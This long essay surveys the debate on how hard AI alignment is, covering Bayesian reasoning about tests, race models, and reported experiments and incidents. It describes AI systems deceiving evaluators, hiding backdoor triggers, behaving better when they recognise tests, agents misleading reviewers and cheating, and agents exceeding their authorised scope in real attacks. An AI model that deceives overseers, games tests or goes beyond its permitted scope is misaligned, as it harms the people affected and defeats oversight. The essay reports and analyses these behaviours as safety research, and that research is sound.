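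*How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates this with Helper, an imaginary AI that is superhumanly good at forecasting. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit. Human experts can't tell, but the person rating the answer would prefer to hear "no". Helper knows the policy will raise the deficit but says "no" anyway, because nobody can penalise the answer yet. It always tells the truth when people can check, so it scores highly on tests of honesty. This is a level 4 problem, which better oversight might solve.

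Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) that if an AI's plan were powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI, people could not check it, because the plan would depend on facts they don't know. He compared this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, which they could study in full without understanding why cold air comes out. Christiano replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. His generalisation is well supported for honest work, but checking becomes harder when the person being checked wants to mislead, as when an auditor is looking for a well-planned fraud rather than an arithmetical mistake.

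*Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic, argues that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that people don't have to do it themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. Since the model would be only about as capable as its developers, they could still understand its work. Leike argues that if humans can solve the problem, a human-level automated researcher can too.

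He thinks this goal is close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing nearly all the research code on his team and reading most of the transcripts of model behaviour. It had also passed the team's brainstorming interview for researchers. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This shows that they find the tools useful, but not that they would trust them to decide which results are correct.

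Leike says that his team has made little progress on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. Alignment research as a whole is one of these tasks. But he thinks that many parts of it have good measures, including performance gap recovered (PGR). Researchers use this to test whether a weak supervisor can bring out a stronger model's full ability:

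PGR = (strong model trained by the weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would reach 90% if it were trained on correct answers. If the model reaches 81% with only the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 missing points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 70%. An automated researcher could try thousands of methods and keep those that raise PGR. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, which people won't have for the problems they can't solve. Researchers would have to assume that a method that works on problems with known answers also works on problems without them.

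A reader of Leike's essay argued that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human science corrects its errors partly because independent groups make different ones. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases, but three copies that always fail together will all miss it in 20%. The reader added that researchers can't simply check the fuzzy decisions separately, because a model makes dozens of them whenever it writes code or chooses what to plot.

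Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives several reasons why people must also work on the hard problems themselves. The hard problems may arrive while alignment research still needs a lot of human work. Developers also have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of the same problems. If they haven't studied the hard problems, they can't say what the automated researcher should do or judge how well it is doing. A race between companies could also leave the automated researcher too little time to finish its work.

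Leike and Hubinger agree that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody has solved the superhuman case. They disagree mainly about whether automated researchers will arrive before the hard problems do. A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* thought it reasonable to hope that each generation of AI could help align the next, but did not think a risk estimate below 1% was justified without a concrete plan for doing so. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks existential risk from misalignment could be reduced to 7%, given political will for international coordination and large investments in safety.

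Hubinger hopes that tools for reading a model's internals can help when its behaviour is no longer informative. A more capable model can pretend to be aligned more convincingly, but it isn't clear that it can get better at pretending without thinking about pretending. Yudkowsky warns that training a model to avoid bad thoughts that a detector catches also trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Both can be right, because developers could use the detector to monitor the model without including its results in the training score. But they would have to resist training the model until the detector stopped flagging bad thoughts.

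Leike's plan would succeed at about level 5. If reading a model's internal workings is essential, alignment is at least a level 6 problem. Yudkowsky thinks no such plan is enough, because a system that can solve the hardest problems is already too dangerous to use.

### Whether AI will be an agent, and whether people can contain it

All these problems matter less if very capable AI remains a tool. Yudkowsky expects it to resist correction because almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation. In the standard example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. MIRI tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would neither resist being shut down nor try to cause its own shutdown. Christiano considers this weak evidence that the problem is hard, because he thinks MIRI would also have failed at most of the problems that established research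 fields routinely solve.

Hubinger's argument about agents depends on how companies will train future systems. Companies can make a lot of money from an AI that does long jobs in the real world, such as running a business. An AI does such jobs better if it gathers resources and influence, so rewarding good performance will strengthen those habits. With enough of this training, he expects the AI to become a consistent agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes their goals, and training based only on results would then stop correcting them. Any of these steps could be wrong. For example, developers might be able to train an AI to run a business well without giving it goals that last beyond each task.

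Byrnes thinks some people will build agents whether or not training produces them by accident. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may decide that the best way to succeed is to build an AI with the same desire. Others may think it wrong to create only obedient minds, or may just want to see what happens. He therefore remains pessimistic even assuming that alignment has an easy technical solution.

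Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", think this debate pays too much attention to the AI itself. They argue that an AI's power depends on what people connect it to and let it do, not just on how capable it is. Organisations already use limited permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs to restrict software and employees, and they could use the same methods for AI. Companies would also want to see an AI perform reliably in minor jobs before giving it important ones, so they would never give those to a system that took its instructions disastrously literally. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major AI risks.

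Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against a clumsy AI, but less well against one that understands the process. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes Planner, an imaginary AI that schedules work in a factory and secretly wants more computing power. It produces excellent schedules for as long as necessary and ignores small opportunities to get that power, while looking for a weakness in the factory's network. Its good record in minor jobs is part of its plan. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that permissions and monitoring don't depend on Planner's good intentions. The disagreement is then about security, specifically whether people using weaker AI systems can keep a stronger one inside the limits they set.

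The disagreement is also about whether all developers will restrict their AI systems. Yudkowsky argues that a safe, restricted AI doesn't remove the danger, because other developers will soon be able to build an unrestricted one. Christiano thinks aligned systems could still reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks, and using up the resources that a rogue AI would need to grow. Both claims depend on more than the design of a single system, which may be why people who agree about the technology still disagree about them.

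LeCun accepts that advanced AI will have objectives and make plans. He proposes building in limits on how it may pursue those objectives, and argues that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. This answers the fear that AI will inherit human ambition, but the instrumental convergence argument doesn't depend on that desire, because gaining power is useful for most objectives. LeCun also expects advanced AI to work differently from today's language models, so he can't cite their good behaviour as evidence that his own design would be safe.

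If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the level a person assigns to alignment on Martin's difficulty scale hardly matters, because safety doesn't depend mainly on aligning the model. Someone who expects AI to become an agent but thinks it can be contained can accept difficulties up to level 7, where researchers run experiments on dangerous systems. If nobody can contain such an AI, those experiments are too dangerous, and researchers need the theory in advance.

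### How much weight to give theory

People who know the same facts still disagree about how hard alignment is. In 2023, Bensinger proposed that four habits of mind explain why so many machine-learning researchers seem unconcerned: they make cautious predictions when they should make cautious decisions, wait for an unmistakable warning that may never come, assume that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and think about extinction in the abstract. He illustrates the first habit with a toll bridge, for which a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected number of cars, but a cautious engineer plans for ten times the expected number.

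These habits could explain why someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% carries on as usual, but they explain much less of the disagreement about the four questions above. Christiano agrees that there may be no clear warning, that people dismiss unfamiliar risks, and that careful reasoning must partly replace trial and error. He still gives a 22% chance of AI takeover, while Yudkowsky considers disaster close to certain. Hubinger and Leike both work on the danger professionally and also disagree. Listing only the reasons why people underestimate a risk is also one-sided. Pessimists may have biases too, such as relying too heavily on a single example like evolution.

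A commenter on Bensinger's essay suggested that many researchers distrust abstract arguments in general and don't hold a definite probability of extinction, even if they write one in a survey. This fits the debate between the 22 forecasters, in which the sceptics wanted demonstrations and the concerned participants were willing to rely on theory. Differences in how much people trust theoretical arguments can also lead to very different estimates. Suppose three people begin with a 1% probability of catastrophe and read the same argument. One thinks the argument is twice as likely to look convincing if the danger is real as if it isn't, another ten times and the third a hundred times. They should end up at about 2%, 9% and 50%, even if they agree on every step of the argument.

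But trust in theory doesn't always lead to pessimism. Pope and Belrose argue from theory that gradient descent would remove a model's secret plan, and they put the risk at 1%. Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's reasoning but finds it too imprecise to support a confident conclusion after several steps, and he asks Yudkowsky for predictions that would test the intuitions behind it. The weight people give to theory explains much of the gap between the alarmed and the indifferent, but people who take theory seriously still disagree about which arguments are correct.

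Yudkowsky also argues that newcomers to a hard field begin as optimists and become cynical when their ideas fail, so they should adopt the cynical view now. This reasoning is valid if people can predict which way their views will move. But Leike became more optimistic. Early in 2025, the behaviour of new models worried him enough to write an internal memo. By January 2026, after developers had reduced much of that behaviour, he wrote that the memo had not aged well and that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky was writing about systems that people can no longer understand, and Leike says that aligning those remains unsolved.

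## What experiments and deployed systems show, and why both sides keep their view

Yudkowsky and Leike can look at the same well-behaved model and keep their opinions, because they disagree about what its behaviour implies about later models. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) complained that he couldn't describe even a hypothetical experiment whose result would make him confident that an AI system was safe, or substantially change his view of how hard alignment is.

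He first wanted someone to describe results that both optimists and pessimists agreed in advance would be a strong reason to change their minds. These results could start out simplified and unrealistic, and researchers could later turn them into experiments they could run. If today's models were too weak for an experiment, forecasters could predict its result.

Karnofsky sketched a deliberately naive experiment. A company trains a model on ratings from people who spend little time on each answer, then asks raters who spend much longer to judge the finished model. If they are satisfied too, that is some evidence that training made the model honest rather than good at fooling hurried raters. He suggested writing down everything wrong with such an experiment and then designing a better one. One flaw is that no human can detect some errors, so even careful raters' approval is weak evidence about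 a system more capable than they are.

### How a passed test can widen the gap

Suppose a model passes its alignment tests. A pessimist was 80% sure beforehand that alignment is hard, and an optimist was 20% sure. Both expected a pass with a probability of 95% if alignment is easy. If it is hard, the optimist thought the tests would usually expose the problem and gave a pass only 30%, while the pessimist gave it 90%. Bayes' rule divides the probability that alignment is hard and the model passes by the total probability of a pass:

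Pessimist: (0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 79%

Optimist: (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7%

The gap between them grows from 60 percentage points to about 72, although both have reasoned correctly from the same result.

A failure would have brought the pessimist and the optimist much closer, to 89% and 78%. But the optimist gave a failure only an 18% chance, and the pessimist only 9%. The pessimist was therefore more confident than the optimist that the model would pass, so a pass doesn't count against the pessimist's view.

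The optimist and the pessimist disagree about the test as well as about alignment. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's 30%, a pass would lower the pessimist's estimate from 80% to 56%, and the gap would shrink to 49 points. On the pessimist's own figures, the estimate would fall below 50% only after 26 independent passes. Tests of one model are rarely independent, because a misaligned model that can pass one can probably pass the next.

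The pessimist's 90% could rest on a misaligned model hiding its goals, but it could also rest on the model being well aligned and the hard problems arising only once people can no longer supervise AI systems. Hubinger's view is closer to the second possibility. In that case, a pass would be an accurate result about the current model but provide very little evidence about later ones.

### Two experiments on training

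In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

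An optimist can reply that if bad habits spread this way, good ones may too. OpenAI researchers later undid the change with only a few hundred harmless examples. But nobody had intended the broader misbehaviour, and Betley's team could also produce models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so testers who left out the trigger would have found nothing wrong. To help choose between these interpretations, researchers could give such a model to a second team without revealing the trigger, and see whether that team's usual repairs remove the behaviour anyway.

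In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of whether training can remove covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 to consider written rules against covert actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

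A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that fairly ordinary training helps. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this belief reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that training had worked partly by making the models better at noticing tests. Measuring how much of the improvement is real would require tasks the models can't distinguish from ordinary work.

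### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of Leike's plan to have AI systems do alignment research. It covered ten failures that already have public tests, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

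For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. Another instance of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the model.

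Like performance gap recovered, the score measured how much of a gap a method closed, here the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

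The agents made progress on all ten failures. On each, the top method also improved the model's score on a further test the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with humans gives the agents an advantage, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from, and each cost about $4 an hour to run. In another experiment, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises, agents also outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

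Chen and colleagues also tried having one AI model align a more capable one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version scored 72%. This is an encouraging sign that each generation can help align the next. But the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger differences.

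The agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, which also confirmed each case of cheating, so any shared blind spots would lower the count.

These results should be very encouraging to someone who thinks alignment consists mostly of fixing visible faults, but much less so to someone who expects the real trouble to come from faults that nobody can measure, because every failure in the study came with a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. Both groups might agree in advance to a test in which another team plants a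 fault that has no public test, so that the agents have to discover it before they can fix it.

### The audit of Claude Opus 5.5

Developers also test the models they release. Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit that examines a model's behaviour in roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company reported that the new model had the best scores of any it had tested and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it was given. Anthropic had also expanded its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

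These scores didn't lower the company's estimate of the risk. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that the alignment risk from Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, was "very low". On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The pessimist in the example responds to tests in the same way, changing the estimate after bad news but not after good news.

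Most of the public evidence about Opus 5.5's alignment comes from Anthropic itself. METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release, but assessed only how much it might speed up AI research, not its alignment. METR also let Anthropic review and edit the summary before approving the final text.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists reasons it could be wrong: the models might be better at covert action or recognise tests more often than it believes, or they might change suddenly as they get larger. Yudkowsky would probably accept much of that list. He and the company disagree mainly about how probable these things are, so the overall rating won't do much to reassure a reader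 who already finds them likely.

As models improve, the argument for the rating changes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its next model and tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low. But he said the model's greater capabilities had weakened several of the supporting claims. Anthropic thought its conclusions still had enough support. He worried that the company could keep dismissing small changes long after the original argument had stopped being credible. He also asked which results would have changed Anthropic's mind about whether the model had crossed the company's cybersecurity threshold, much as Karnofsky asked about alignment in general.

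People who agree on a threshold in advance can still disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems that double the pace of the company's research. According to thezvi, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached it, although the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He objected that the evidence didn't rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a financial filing that it considered the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

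### When a model recognises a test

An alignment test is informative only if a model behaves the same way during the test as outside it. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this assumption is in doubt. For each audit transcript, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge rated how strongly the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect an important choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts in which the evidence for this was strong:

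| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It might make the model more careful. It might also make it more reckless, if it thinks nothing in the test is real.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its audit transcripts and recognises the test in 43%. Suppose also that it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but would have misbehaved in those transcripts as often as in the rest if it hadn't recognised them as tests. Its true rate would then be 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. The audit would still be useful, because it would be wrong by less than a factor of two. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, the true rate would be ten times the measured one. The error could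 be even larger if the model mainly recognised the most serious scenarios.

Even a misaligned model that doesn't recognise a test may pass it because its evaluators can't judge its work, as with the imaginary forecaster Helper. A misaligned model is therefore more likely to pass as it becomes more capable. The optimist's estimate of 30% could be right for today's models but much too low for later ones.

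Optimists can reasonably reply that if aligned and misaligned models would pass every test equally often, no result could count for or against the pessimists' view, and pessimists couldn't cite failed tests as support. Pessimists therefore have to predict something observable, such as that models will behave worse when they don't suspect a test, that fixes will stop working on more capable models, or that deployed systems will cause more trouble than their tests suggested.

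The evidence on these predictions is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they were less aware of being tested. Chen and colleagues found that fixes still worked on larger models, though all of those models were far less capable than the ones pessimists worry about. A pessimist who expects trouble only from superhuman systems can accept both results, but should then say what they expect to see before such systems exist. If they expect to see nothing, their confidence has to rest on theory, because today's experiments can't support it.

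### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents when roughly 700 of them took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The attack ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

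Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it did so because the model did not stay reliably within its authorised scope.

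Optimists can point out that these were hacking tests, that people had set some of them up wrongly, and that nobody died. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, so they weren't preparing to take over anything. OpenAI found the problem with Astra before releasing the model. On this view, small failures are giving developers the warnings they need, as Christiano predicted.

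The agents' modest goal offers limited reassurance, because instrumental convergence predicts that even a system with an ordinary task may seek access that nobody gave it, and these agents did roughly that. OpenAI also took a week to discover what its agents had done, and better-hidden actions by more capable agents could take much longer to find. But none of this shows that the agents had lasting goals of their own, or that further training can't correct the behaviour.

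If developers are learning from these incidents, later models should exceed their limits less often, even as they become more capable. The early evidence is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in a simulation with some of its safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic reports the opposite trend for Opus 5.5. Because the tests were different, the results can't show which company's methods work better.

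Testing agents one at a time may also understate the problem. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Finding out whether the Hugging Face attack was a one-off would require testing large groups of agents.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Few of the researchers in this debate have published a new probability in response to these results. Hubinger's lower estimate for the risk from learning to predict text and Leike's growing optimism both came before the incidents, and Leike didn't give a number. After the incidents, Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low". The summaries of its system cards don't give a probability for either rating, so outsiders can't easily compare the change with anyone's p(doom).

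People may be changing their minds without saying so. But the updating example gives another reason to expect views to change little. A pessimist can argue that a dangerous model would also do well on the tests, and an optimist can blame an incident on a badly designed test. Either may be right in a particular case, but someone who always explains away unwelcome results will not learn from experiments.

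Researchers could test how often a misaligned model would pass, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. One team could deliberately train 20 misaligned models, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask a second team to find them. Missing six would support the optimist's estimate of 30%, while missing 18 would support the pessimist's 90%. Anthropic relies partly on related evidence in its Risk Report, arguing that experience with adversarially designed training makes unknown severe misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

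A pessimist could object that faults people plant on purpose may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. The result would also apply only to models of about the same ability, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each generation. Even so, both sides could predict beforehand what share of the faulty models would be missed. If that share rose steadily with capability, optimists would have a reason to worry before any model became too dangerous to test.

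## What a clearer view of difficulty would change: caution or competition

If tests like these eventually settled how hard alignment is, the answer would, Karnofsky thinks, change what governments, companies and funders should do, because they have to weigh helping a careful developer stay ahead against campaigning for caution. Helping a careful developer usually means giving it more money and computing power, which pushes its rivals to hurry too. Campaigns for caution are most likely to persuade developers who are already careful, so the lead may pass to one who ignores the advice.

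Evidence that alignment is very hard would favour coordination and delay, and Karnofsky thinks funders could then usefully spend huge sums on persuasion alone. Evidence that it is easy would instead favour backing the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely, even if this sped up development. If alignment looked intractable only for systems based on deep learning, funders could support other approaches to AI and argue against further investment in deep learning.

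### Karnofsky's two frames

Karnofsky describes both sides of the trade-off in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He ranks several ways the world could pass through the arrival of transformative AI. Misaligned AI is the worst. A world in which rival countries with extremely advanced technology rush to outgrow or attack one another is almost as bad, because one of them might impose a dictatorship that never ends. He thinks it would be better if countries negotiated limits in advance, and best if they coordinated well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decided what future they wanted.

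Haste makes both bad outcomes more likely, so people who favour caution want to slow things down and build trust between the major powers. They might organise international conferences like those that tried to reduce the risk of war between nuclear powers, or discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI.

People who hold the competition frame care most about who develops powerful AI first, since that government or company would make many of the decisions about what follows. They might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a company whose leaders they trust.

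Karnofsky takes both the caution and competition frames seriously but expects people to overrate competition. Helping the good side win is more exciting than preventing an impersonal disaster, and speeding up a favoured company can make its supporters rich. People also tend to be too sure which side is good. These are reasons for people to distrust their own enthusiasm for racing, but they don't show that racing is wrong. An authoritarian government might use AI to entrench itself, whatever the motives of the people who warn about it.

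Someone can also favour moving fast now so that there is room for caution later. If one country gained a large enough lead, it could later slow down without being overtaken and make sure its systems were aligned. This plan only works if the leader does slow down.

### A toy model of the choice

A simple model shows how the choice could depend on difficulty. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let the best possible future be worth 1 and a future run by misaligned AI be worth 0. The expected value of the future is then:

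Value = (1 − *m*)(1 − *wL*)

Here *m* is the chance that AI is misaligned, *w* is the chance that aligned AI ends up in the wrong hands, and *L* is the share of the future's value lost if that happens. Suppose *L* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.2 if careful developers race. If they slow down, *w* rises to 0.5, but the extra time halves *m*.

| Chance of misalignment when racing | Value of racing | Value of caution |
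|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.360 | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| 6% | 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846 | 0.97 × 0.75 = 0.728 |

Caution is better than racing only if alignment is hard enough. The two are equally good when 0.90(1 − *m*) = 0.75(1 − *m*/2), which gives an *m* of about 0.29.

This threshold is close to the middle of expert opinion. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the median answer to the misalignment question was 30%. If all the respondents accepted the other numbers in the model, they would split almost evenly between caution and racing. The comparison is rough because they estimated the risk given however much haste or care they expected, whereas *m* is the risk in a race.

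Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Changed assumption | Caution is better if *m* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| The wrong hands lose 20% of the future's value, not 50% | 12% |
| The wrong hands lose 90% of it | 50% |
| Caution raises *w* only to 0.3 | 11% |
| Caution removes a tenth of the misalignment risk, not half | 67% |
| Caution halves the risk only if the right hands still lead | 38% |
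| Caution doesn't change who leads | 0% |

Two people who both put the risk at 40% could disagree about what to do because one thinks delay would halve the risk and the other thinks it would barely help. How much delay would help is part of what people mean by difficulty. If alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine, a short delay might remove most of the risk, but if it is more like P versus NP, even decades might not be enough.

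In that case, slowing down may not be the cautious choice. Suppose a permanent, enforceable ban on superhuman AI would give a future worth 0.4, because people would keep control but lose most of AI's benefits. If delay halves the risk, the ban is the best option only when *m* is above 93%. If delay removes just a tenth of the risk, the ban is best from 56% upwards, and a slowdown is never the best of the three. So someone who doubts that research will ever succeed has good reason to reject a slowdown and ask for a ban.

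The model also gives a rough value for finding out how hard alignment is. Consider someone who thinks an *m* of 60% and an *m* of 6% are equally likely. Their average is 33%, which is above the threshold, so they should choose caution, with an expected value of about 0.63. If they could learn the true figure first, they would choose caution if *m* is 60% and racing if it is 6%, raising the expected value to about 0.69. Learning the figure is therefore worth 0.06, or 6% of the value of the best possible future, which would justify an enormous research budget.

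Better evidence about the difficulty of alignment has its full value only if it arrives before people choose between caution and competition, and only if they believe it. It has no value to someone whose risk estimates all fall on the same side of their threshold for choosing caution. For example, a person unsure whether the risk is 40% or 90% would choose caution either way.

### When difficulty does not decide

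Some forms of caution add little risk of their own. If slowing down raised the chance of the wrong actors leading in AI from 20% to only 21%, the threshold in the model would fall to about 1%. This may be why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who thought extinction from AI very unlikely, still gave AI risk the largest share of extra money. Such people would oppose low-risk precautions only if better evidence that alignment is easy made their estimates of the danger very low.

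In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, is that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. That concern would remain even if alignment were proved easy, although Altman and Brockman would allow the limits to change as confidence in alignment methods grows.

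An easy problem can also go unsolved. The essay that replied to Hubinger about the steam engine compares superintelligence with the first steam-powered vehicle, which Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. Earlier steam machines were stationary and needed no brakes, so Cugnot didn't include any, and he is said to have driven into a wall. He could have added brakes afterwards, but developers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt. Even if alignment is easy and methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones, the essay puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10%.

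That figure is an offhand guess, but the point behind it matters for the toy model, because *m* also depends on whether the winner of a race uses the methods researchers have found. A technically easy problem could have an *m* of 40% in a reckless industry, which would be enough to favour caution.

Others reject a pause because they don't think anyone could enforce it. If only the careful developers stop, the others carry on, and the delay doesn't make the first system to arrive any safer. In the model, caution would then raise *w* without lowering *m*, so racing would be the better choice however hard alignment is. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to a pause that includes every serious competitor, where the main question is whether inspectors could detect cheating.

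People also disagree about whose victory would be bad. An American official and a Chinese official might both put *m* at 20% and accept the formula, but each would conclude that their own country should race, because each would treat the other country's victory as the bad outcome. Agreement about alignment wouldn't stop that race unless both thought the risk was above their thresholds, or found a way to slow down together without giving up their positions.

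### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

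A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind which of them wins, as long as the winner's AI is safe, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept defeat as long as:

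*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. If neither team has a lead, both set their safety level at 0, even though both understand the danger perfectly.

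We can add difficulty to the model by assuming that each unit of safety requires giving up *d* times as much progress. The leader's safety level then becomes Δ/(*de*). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, doubling *d* from 1 to 2 raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. Harder alignment makes a race more dangerous, as the caution frame suggests. But a bigger lead makes it safer, because the leader can take more precautions without falling behind, so the model also gives some support to helping a careful developer get further ahead.

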